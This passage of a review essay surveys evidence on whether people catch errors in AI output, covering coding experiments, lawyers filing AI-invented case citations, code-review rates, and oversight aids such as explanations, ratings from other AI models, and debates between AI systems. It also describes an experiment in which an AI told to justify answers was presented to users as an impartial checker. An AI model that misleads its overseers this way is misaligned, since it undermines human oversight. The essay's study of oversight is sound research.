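| Written with AI | 80.0% | 3.4% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 12.7% | 4 min 8 s |

Each person searched all three kinds of program, so differences in ability between people can't explain the results. Out of four errors, participants missed on average about 0.5 in the programs they had written alone and 0.8 in those written with AI. They rarely marked correct code as wrong in either kind, so they weren't just more suspicious of one. The researchers' statistical test compared the time needed per error, and the difference between these two conditions was only just significant (p = 0.043).

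Using AI had also saved participants about ten minutes of programming, while the search took only half a minute longer. For programs this small, someone could use AI, spend some of the saved time checking the code again, and still finish sooner than without AI. But few people seem to do this. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how much participants had tested their programs with and without AI, and ten of them admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One regarded any remaining faults as something to deal with later.

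Participants also said how they had found each error. They remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in programs they had written alone, and for 34% of those they found in programs written with AI. That is about 2.1 and 1.1 remembered errors out of four. They found about 1.4 errors in the programs written alone and 2.1 in those written with AI by other means, such as working out what the code did. The advantage of writing the code therefore seems to come from remembering the correct version.

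The experiment provides limited evidence about AI errors because participants had already seen the correct code. Their programs had passed the researchers' tests before errors were planted in them. When an AI's code is wrong from the start, the user has no correct version to remember and has to notice the fault through general knowledge of programming. That knowledge helped in the experiment. Each additional point that participants gave themselves for programming skill, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 37% less time per error. Having written the code without AI was associated with about 22% less.

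The participants also knew that the programs contained errors. People using AI rarely know this, and errors are much easier to miss when nobody has said they are there.

Oertel and colleagues came close to observing real AI errors too. One task was to write a program that converted percentages into grades. When the researchers tried it beforehand, the chatbot's first attempt was wrong ten times out of ten, so participants who did this task with AI probably received faulty code. Because the researchers tested every program before accepting it, they could have counted how many people handed in the AI's mistakes and compared that with how well each person understood the code, but the paper gives no such count.

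The other experiments don't make this comparison either. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions test a relevant skill, but in a quiz rather than on new AI output. The simulated AI in the logic puzzles never made a mistake. So nobody has yet shown that people who understand less because AI did the work later miss more of its errors. This is plausible, though, because people with higher numeracy scores caught more wrong answers in the calculator experiments.

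Shen and Tamkin's design could, with little extra effort, test whether developers who learned less are worse at checking AI-written code. After the quiz, the researchers could show all the developers new AI-written programs that use Trio, some of them faulty, and record how many faults each person found and how much correct code each person wrongly flagged. If they also let half of each group run tests or ask a second AI, they could see whether this help makes up for having learned less.

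## Surveys, field records and incidents

To find out how people check AI output at work, researchers have to ask them, watch them or study records of what happened. These sources cover real jobs and real consequences, but nobody has planted the errors, so researchers can rarely tell how many a person had the chance to catch.

### What users report about their own checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI. For each task, the workers reported whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made six mental activities, such as analysing and evaluating, more or less effortful. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. Some said they struggled to improve the AI's answers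 in fields they didn't know, which fits what Oakley and colleagues say about refining AI output.

But the researchers did not see the AI's output, so nobody knows whether it contained errors or whether the workers caught them. Effort is a poor guide to either. Someone who reads no Polish could spend an hour checking an AI's Polish translation and miss a mistake that a native speaker would see in a minute. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators worked at least as hard on the more persuasive answers and still approved more of the wrong ones. Reporting little effort isn't necessarily a bad sign either, because a worker who trusts AI with routine emails may have learned that it writes them well.

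Self-confidence is also different from knowledge. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who considered themselves knowledgeable were not significantly better at judging a chatbot's answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to observe their own critical thinking, so they asked participants about visible signs of it, such as comparing an answer with another source. They first gave participants examples of such checks, which may have clarified the question but may also have suggested what to report.

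Interviews have a similar problem. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 ChatGPT users, mainly about gender bias, but also asked them how they knew whether an answer was correct. Most said they could generally tell, especially if they knew the topic. Some searched Google, and one looked for odd wording, which won't help with a wrong answer that reads well.

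The interviewees could remember only the errors they had noticed. Someone who misses nine out of ten errors in her own field will remember the one she caught, and may conclude that she is good at spotting errors. The interviewees are probably right that knowledge helps, given the experiments with calculators and trivia questions, but the interviews add little evidence for it.

### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

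Martin-Boyle and colleagues avoided some of these problems by watching people check AI answers. Ten scientists at a NASA research centre, with 10 to 45 years of experience, each chose three papers they had written and asked an AI system twelve questions about them. They then read the answers for the first time and said aloud what they thought. Few people would have better subject knowledge for this task. The system ran on a small, old model, so it made many mistakes.

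All ten scientists noticed places where the system had misinterpreted a paper. When one asked what a diffractive optic was, the answer mentioned reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The scientist objected that such a device works by diffraction, as its name suggests. Oakley and colleagues describe this kind of detection.

But Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that only one of the ten scientists set out to check the citations. Others came across false ones by accident, such as one who noticed errors in their own name. After the researchers gave everyone a list of specific errors to look for, many more scientists found false citations (eight according to a table in the paper, though only five are named in the text). The system was answering from the scientists' own papers, so they could easily have checked most of these details earlier.

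The researchers suggest that the scientists may not have known that AI systems invent citations, and that checking the citations was tedious in a limited session. More knowledge of physics would not have helped with either problem. But the study had no group of non-experts, so it doesn't show how many of the other errors a layperson would have missed.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have also failed to check citations, with more serious consequences. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, the claimant's lawyers filed a document that cited at least six nonexistent decisions and included quotations from them. They had used ChatGPT for research because their subscription to a legal database gave them limited access to federal decisions.

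When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and found that they had acted in bad faith, citing their "conscious avoidance".

Legal training does little to help lawyers recognise an invented case on sight. No lawyer knows every decision, so an unfamiliar name such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* is no surprise. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that newer models cite more cases per document, and less standard ones, so a lawyer is even less likely to recognise them. In a 2025 case that *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes, the opposing lawyers had every reason to look for weaknesses in the other side's argument, but they apparently didn't notice the fabricated citations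 until the California Court of Appeal raised the matter.

Looking up the case is much more reliable, and finding out that a case doesn't exist takes little legal knowledge. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points to free tools that anyone can use. The lawyers in *Mata* could have consulted a law library if their subscription didn't cover the decisions. The immediate reason invented cases reached the court was that nobody made this check, not that the lawyers lacked legal knowledge.

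Some lawyers may have skipped the check because they misunderstood the tool. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they didn't know AI could make things up or thought it was like Westlaw, a database of real decisions. This is a convenient excuse, and in *Mata* it can't explain why the lawyers defended the cited cases after others had questioned them.

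More recent misunderstandings are subtler. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the commentator Markus Brinsa recounts how nonexistent cases got into eight filings by lawyers for the insurer State Farm. The lawyer who had used the AI believed that it drew on her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself, but it did neither. Even a real connection to Westlaw doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

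Some people may not think of themselves as using AI. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case in the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes the report, which said the reference apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search.

Errors about real cases are harder to check. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly.

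Someone who only looked up the case names would not have found these errors. Finding them required reading the decisions and understanding what the judges had decided, which is much easier with legal training. Subject knowledge may therefore be close to necessary for catching this kind of error without other help. But it wasn't enough here, since the plaintiffs' lawyer had legal training and a specific warning and still left the errors in.

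### What incident records leave out

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He had logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by that date, a pace that would bring about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

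A case enters the database only after several things have happened. Suppose people prepare N court documents with AI, and the AI invents a case in a share e of them. The people filing them catch and correct a share d of these errors, and courts notice and write about a share r of the rest. The number of recorded cases is then:

N × e × (1 − d) × r

In a hypothetical example with 100,000 drafts (N), 5% of them (e), or 5,000, contain an invented case. If the filers correct 90% of these and courts discuss half of the rest in writing, the database gains 250 cases. It also gains 250 if the filers correct only half and courts discuss a tenth of the rest. The filers are far more careful in the first scenario, but the database doesn't record the errors they caught.

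For the same reason, the recent fall is hard to interpret. It could reflect better models, as Charlotin suggests, which would reduce e, but it could also reflect more careful lawyers, who would increase d, or courts that stopped commenting, which would reduce r. Charlotin may also find more of the recent cases later. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall, although the models it names, such as GPT-5.1, are now old.

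Incident records are also poor evidence about who makes more mistakes. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) breaks down 1,345 incidents recorded by April 2026, which involved 803 people representing themselves, 509 lawyers and 16 judges. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee attributes 64% of his entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. He warns that these figures describe his collection and do not show how often each group makes errors.

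The counts of 509 incidents for lawyers and 803 for self-represented people don't show whether legal knowledge protects lawyers from AI errors, because the error rates depend on how many AI-assisted documents each group filed. Lawyers' error rate would be about a sixth of self-represented people's if they filed four times as many documents, but higher if they filed half as many. Even a lower rate wouldn't show that their knowledge was the reason, since lawyers also have assistants, research subscriptions and a licence to lose.

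Errors that nobody catches are missing from incident records too. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated the program. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors see one patient at a time, so they could hardly have worked out these rates from their own experience, however much they knew about sepsis.

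### Endoscopists before and after AI

Hospitals also record routine examinations, so researchers can compare rates instead of just counting failures. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues used such records to study 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after.

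Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors seem to have become worse at finding adenomas on their own.

However, the patients may have changed. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients they thought were at higher risk, those examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers still found about 31% lower odds of detection after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Sánchez adds that the season or a longer trend might explain the fall. Similar centres that hadn't introduced AI could have revealed such a trend, but the comparison did not include any.

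Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have searched less thoroughly because they were used to waiting for a mark on the screen. The randomised experiments on understanding are about people who never learned something, which is a different problem. If these doctors had lost the habit of searching, practice without AI would probably help them more than lessons about adenomas.

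In a randomised trial of 685 patients elsewhere, AI raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, so the finding doesn't mean that patients were worse off with AI. A loss of unassisted skill matters when the system is switched off or misses something. Physicians have shown automation bias in experiments, which suggests that misses by the system are a real danger, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure this.

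### Twice as much code, with a smaller share reviewed by people

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues usually review before accepting). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company's labels attributed about 90% of changes to AI.

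The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. People did more reviews in total, but not enough to keep up, and the company increasingly relied on AI reviewers.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
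| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. If AI had added a lot of obviously broken code that nobody checked, developers would probably have had to undo more of it. The researchers therefore see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out other problems. Reversals don't capture every defect or outage, or how hard the code will be to maintain.

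Developers can only undo a fault after someone has found it. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and developers find and undo half of those within a few months, so they reverse 2% of all changes. If 8% are faulty but developers find and undo only a quarter of those in the same time, they still reverse 2%. Security flaws can easily stay hidden, and they were more common in the agent-written code that Baumann and colleagues studied.

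Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while changes of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with new faults in AI-written code or old faults that developers finally had time to fix. One result favours the second explanation. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. This is a rough test, because the researchers didn't know which files each fix had altered.

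The stable reversal rate could therefore mean that the checking was adequate, that the AI code needed little checking, or that errors remain undiscovered. It also can't show how much the developers' knowledge contributed, because He and colleagues did not measure what the developers knew. Some who approved changes without comment may have read them carefully, while others may have relied on the AI reviewer.

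*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the open-source AI projects it examined, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active users of AI may account for much of it.

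*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person working with AI went through without an explicit review. Changes from people with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. If these contributors also knew the code less well, they most needed a knowledgeable reviewer.

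## Experiments with aids that replace the user's own knowledge

A company with too few knowledgeable reviewers could give its other reviewers aids, such as an explanation of the AI's answer, a rating from a second AI or a list of the tool's usual mistakes. If these aids let people with little subject knowledge catch errors as well as people who know the subject, reviewers would not need that knowledge to catch those errors. Proof checkers already make it almost unnecessary for checking the individual steps of a proof.

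An aid must also raise few false alarms, since one that flagged every answer would catch every error but be useless. Ideally, researchers would test both novices and knowledgeable people, each with and without the aid. Very few have done so, so most of the evidence shows how much an aid helps but not whether it enables novices to do as well as knowledgeable people.

### Explanations

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested explanations with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The questions require careful reading but no knowledge of law. Eighty science and engineering students each answered ten difficult questions and earned money for every right answer. They saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong. Some students also saw one of three aids.

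| Shown with ChatGPT-5's answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers rejected | Students' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 27.5% | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% | 72.5% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 36.2% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's probability for each option | 35.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% |

Seeing ChatGPT-5's own explanations helped students correct more of its errors and reject fewer of its right answers. These students were the only group to do better than the 60% that ChatGPT-5 scored alone, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Some may have noticed that an answer was wrong and then chosen another wrong one, so the share of errors they detected could be higher than the share they corrected.

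The experiment had only 20 students per group. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how many of these questions the students could have answered by themselves. The paper reports the same test statistic for corrected errors and overall accuracy, which suggests that one of them was copied by mistake.

Explanations did not help with visual puzzles, in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. In a second experiment, 100 students did ten of these puzzles each, and the AI was again right on six. Students who saw a written explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though the differences between the aids could be due to chance. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation afterwards barely changed accuracy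 (48.8%) but made the students more confident.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to connect a verbal explanation with a picture. That may be right, but the two kinds of task also used different AI models, and ChatGPT-5 may have written better explanations.

### Giving people the source instead

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared explanations, which give users reasons to believe an answer, with sources, which let users check it themselves. They asked 162 members of the American public to judge AI answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and a third saw only an AI's explanation.

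The paper reports how often people judged an answer correctly and how often they accepted one. If d is the share of wrong answers that people caught, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3 × (2d − 1). With the full article, the difference is 85.7% − 71.5%, or 14.2 percentage points, so d is about 74%. The first two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| What people could see | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Overall accuracy | Time per correct judgement |
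|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 85.7% | 46 seconds |
| Three matching paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 83.1% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 80.8% | 25 seconds |

People with the AI explanation missed most of the errors, but their overall accuracy was not significantly lower, because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. The explanation seems to have made people readier to accept an answer without making them much worse at telling right from wrong. A standard measure of that ability, d′, is 0 for someone who guesses, and is roughly 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 when calculated from the rates in the table. Accepting answers more readily matters little unless a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, as it is when the error is a wrong drug dose and the false alarm takes someone a minute to check.

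The participants also had good reason to accept the explanation. The researchers told them that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but had actually instructed that AI to justify the answer. Sometimes it explained why the answer was wrong anyway. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people mistake an attempt to justify an answer for an impartial check, and an AI instructed to check the answers might have helped more.

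The other two groups are some of the best evidence against the claim that subject knowledge is necessary. Irons and colleagues chose the articles to be unfamiliar, yet people who could see the relevant text caught about three-quarters of the errors or more, without needing to know about animals. However, the articles were written for the general public, and some errors were easy to see once people had the text, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland. A layperson would find it much harder to check AI output against a court decision or a clinical trial report. The experiment also had no group of conservation biologists, who might have caught nearly all the errors.

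Other experiments also tend to favour sources. In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report that citations and noticeable inconsistencies reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The LSAT result looks like an exception. This may be because Cohen's students could compare each explanation with the question in front of them, whereas people who saw explanations in the other experiment couldn't open the article. Researchers could test this by giving people the same explanations with and without the source.

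### What an explanation leaves out

Readers also find some flaws in an explanation more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short text about a moral situation, along with an AI's step-by-step reasoning and verdict. In most cases, the researchers had planted an error in the reasoning. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

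| Reasoning shown | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Something important left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture. But they can notice an omission only by thinking of the missing point themselves. People missed about 60% of the omissions even though the cases required no specialist knowledge. They would probably miss more in a subject they didn't know.

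This is a serious weakness of explanations as an aid, because omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in reasoning they had not altered.

Confident phrases such as "without doubt" also lowered the odds that someone would report an error, by about 39% compared with neutral wording. This estimate combines responses to sound and flawed reasoning, so the drop may partly reflect fewer false alarms.

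### Ratings from other AI models

A user who can't judge an explanation might do better with a simple warning from another AI. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Their first trial had found that errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered physicians' scores. In the new trial, 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

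Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a matching traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three AI models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

All the participants were physicians, so the trial shows that ratings can help experts use what they know, but not that ratings can replace that knowledge. A layperson can understand a red light as easily as a physician can. But as in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, a warning doesn't supply a better answer.

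The abstract also gives only the overall difference in scores. The ratings may have raised scores on the three faulty cases by helping physicians reject bad advice, and lowered scores on the other three by making them distrust good advice. The overall gain suggests that the first effect was larger, but readers can't work out from it how large either effect was, or how much the traffic light and the benchmark figure each contributed.

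The planted errors may also have made the ratings look more useful than they would be in practice. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar texts may make it too and give it a green light.

An AI's own probabilities can serve as a warning without a second model. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was clearly more probable than its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when students saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The rule would have corrected fewer of the AI's errors than the students did (31.2% compared with 37.5%) but rejected only 5% of its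 right answers instead of about 24%. The researchers calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so the rule needs testing on new ones. The probabilities were also less useful for the LSAT questions, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

### Teaching people where the tool fails

Knowledge of an AI tool might be quicker to teach than medicine or law, but general warnings seem to achieve little. According to Blanchard and colleagues, medical students who saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who didn't see it. Specific descriptions of where an AI tends to fail look more promising. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues cite, such descriptions improved people's checking in three kinds of task.

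In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried to teach people the weaknesses of GPT-3.5 on exam questions from many subjects. The lesson did not make people more accurate when they answered questions with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that the lesson had worked but that the test was unable to show it. For example, a person may rightly distrust the model on a statistics question but still give a wrong answer because she can't do statistics.

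The researchers therefore asked 20 people only whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, before and after a lesson on its strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when it would fail. This is encouraging, but the study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice, so some may have improved just by reconsidering them. Most participants had a connection to AI research, since the researchers recruited doctoral students in the field and their friends.

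The lesson also made predictions worse in four subjects. For moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, although for questions about general world facts it rose from 13% to 87%. People seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. Tool knowledge may therefore depend on a little subject knowledge, because a user who knows that a chatbot is bad at a certain kind of problem still has to recognise such problems.

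Even perfect use of such a rule would catch only some errors. Stringham and colleagues define a pattern's coverage as the share of all the model's errors that fall under it, and its error ratio as the number of wrong answers under it divided by the number of right ones. They considered a pattern worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones.

On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which covered 11.2%. Someone who learned that pattern and always acted on it would avoid those errors, but with an error ratio of exactly 0.5, she would also lose two right answers for each wrong one she avoided.

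Both models are now old, and two models are not enough to establish a trend. But if better models make fewer recognisable kinds of error, there will be less to teach users about where they fail. Users would also have to learn new error patterns whenever a company replaced its model.

### Checking a translation without knowing the language

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether an aid can replace subject knowledge, because it compared people who knew French with people who didn't. The 45 participants listened to French passages, saw an AI's English translation, and decided which sentences to send to a professional translator.

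A separate AI program then used the English text to answer a question about the passage. For 11 of the 16 passages, errors in the original translation had caused the program to answer wrongly. Participants earned 12 points if the program answered correctly, minus a deduction for each sentence they had sent, and lost 6 points if it answered wrongly. If someone had sent every sentence, the program would have answered correctly every time, but they would have scored zero. High accuracy therefore shows that a participant caught the important errors, but if their score was still low, they also sent many sentences unnecessarily.

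Some participants saw a written transcript of the French, some saw highlights on parts of the translation that seemed wrong, and some had no aid.

| Command of French | No aid | Transcript | Highlighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64% correct, 40 points | 61% correct, 34 points | 69% correct, 42 points |
| Intermediate | 60% correct, 30 points | 71% correct, 57 points | 71% correct, 34 points |
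| Fluent | 70% correct, 71 points | 70% correct, 54 points | 69% correct, 43 points |

With highlights, people with basic French got almost as many questions right as fluent speakers who had no aid, but they scored only 42 points to the fluent speakers' 71. They found the errors only by sending too many sentences, often because they sent whatever the program had highlighted. The aid nearly replaced knowledge of French when measured by accuracy alone, but not when false alarms were also counted.

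Each group in the table had only four to seven people, so one unusually good or bad participant could change these averages a lot. The highlights also had an unfair advantage because the program that produced them could compare the translation with a correct English text, which nobody would have in real life.

The transcript helped people with intermediate French the most. People with basic French did slightly worse with it, probably because they couldn't read it well enough to compare it with the English. So an aid can widen the gap between those who know a little and those who know almost nothing. Fluent speakers scored lower with either aid. Han and colleagues suggest that those with a transcript may have listened less carefully.

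Practice didn't close the gap either. Over the 16 passages, intermediate and fluent participants became better at choosing only the sentences that mattered, while those with basic French tended to send more and more sentences.

### Debates between AI systems

A critic that points out a particular flaw could be more useful than a highlight, and in a debate each AI system acts as the other's critic. In theory this lets a judge settle questions that she couldn't answer herself. Early experiments gave the debaters a large advantage over the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes 2024 work by Khan and colleagues in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in that setting, and more persuasive debaters helped them more.

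A judge in such an experiment can't read the text but might understand it well if she could. Many users of AI have the opposite problem, such as a patient who can open the medical paper a chatbot cites but may not understand it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also notes that research on debate has often studied judges who lack decisive evidence. Carro and colleagues report that in earlier studies where debaters had no hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than asking the judge directly.

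Carro and colleagues tested judges who lacked knowledge by choosing ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). The judges first chose which of two statements they thought was true. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which defended one statement in three short turns, and chose again. Neither copy had a text that the judges couldn't see.

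The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance. However, they started below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because many began with a mistaken belief about the subject, and their final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing. The percentages suggest there were 92 judges, and 92 coin tosses would give a result at least this far from 50%, in either direction, about one time in six.

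In another group, people questioned a single AI adviser that had to argue for one of the statements, whether it was true or not. Their accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of debate. Ordinary chatbots don't argue for the wrong answer half the time, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that a single adviser can look artificially weak if it has to defend an answer it would not endorse.

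Combining several judges worked better. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy after the debate was 65.3%, up from 45.8%. Discussing the debate afterwards in groups did not help, and accuracy stayed at about 62%.

Confidence was a useful guide to which judgements to trust. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all the judges in that analysis. But only 28% of judgements were made with that much confidence. An institution could accept those and save some of an expert's time, but it would still need the expert for the rest.

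People may do better on subjects they have already heard about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 were 70.1% accurate after debates about factual claims, while AI judges imitating people with such views were 78.5% accurate. But replacing the human judge with an AI does not reliably improve accuracy. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate, did not improve several other models, and made one small model much less accurate.

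None of these experiments had specialists judge the same claims. A biologist might well reject a false statement about mirror life before the debate began, and there is no evidence yet that a layperson can match her by reading the debate. Overall accuracy in choosing between two statements also doesn't separate the errors people catch from the right answers they reject. To measure both, researchers could show people a chatbot's answer first, then a critic's objections, and record how often the objections lead them to correct a wrong judgement or abandon a right one.

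### When even experts often disagree

An AI adviser would be most valuable where there is no source to look up and no test to run. Choosing a research project is an example, since nobody can tell whether it was worth doing until long afterwards. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research by comparing the models' choices with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs of proposals.

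The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would have agreed 77% of the time. Random choices on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely better than chance.

The human figure of 77% is also less reliable than it looks. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only about 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they had talked with a partner, counting only judgements they felt strongly about, and to 77% for pairs of proposals whose scores also differed by at least two points out of five. The 77% is an estimate based on scores from different people. A more usual calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Expertise therefore leads to fairly consistent judgements about the clearest cases and much less consistent ones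 about the rest. Some early disagreements were unrelated to expertise and arose because one researcher had misread a proposal.

The scores measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong, so a model that spotted a promising idea the researchers had undervalued would lose marks for it. But the models also seem to have had trouble when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed with the experts on only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same one. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, in those pairs, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question.

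Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better in the same test, scoring near chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents. Someone who can't judge research proposals herself would learn little from asking one of these models which to fund.
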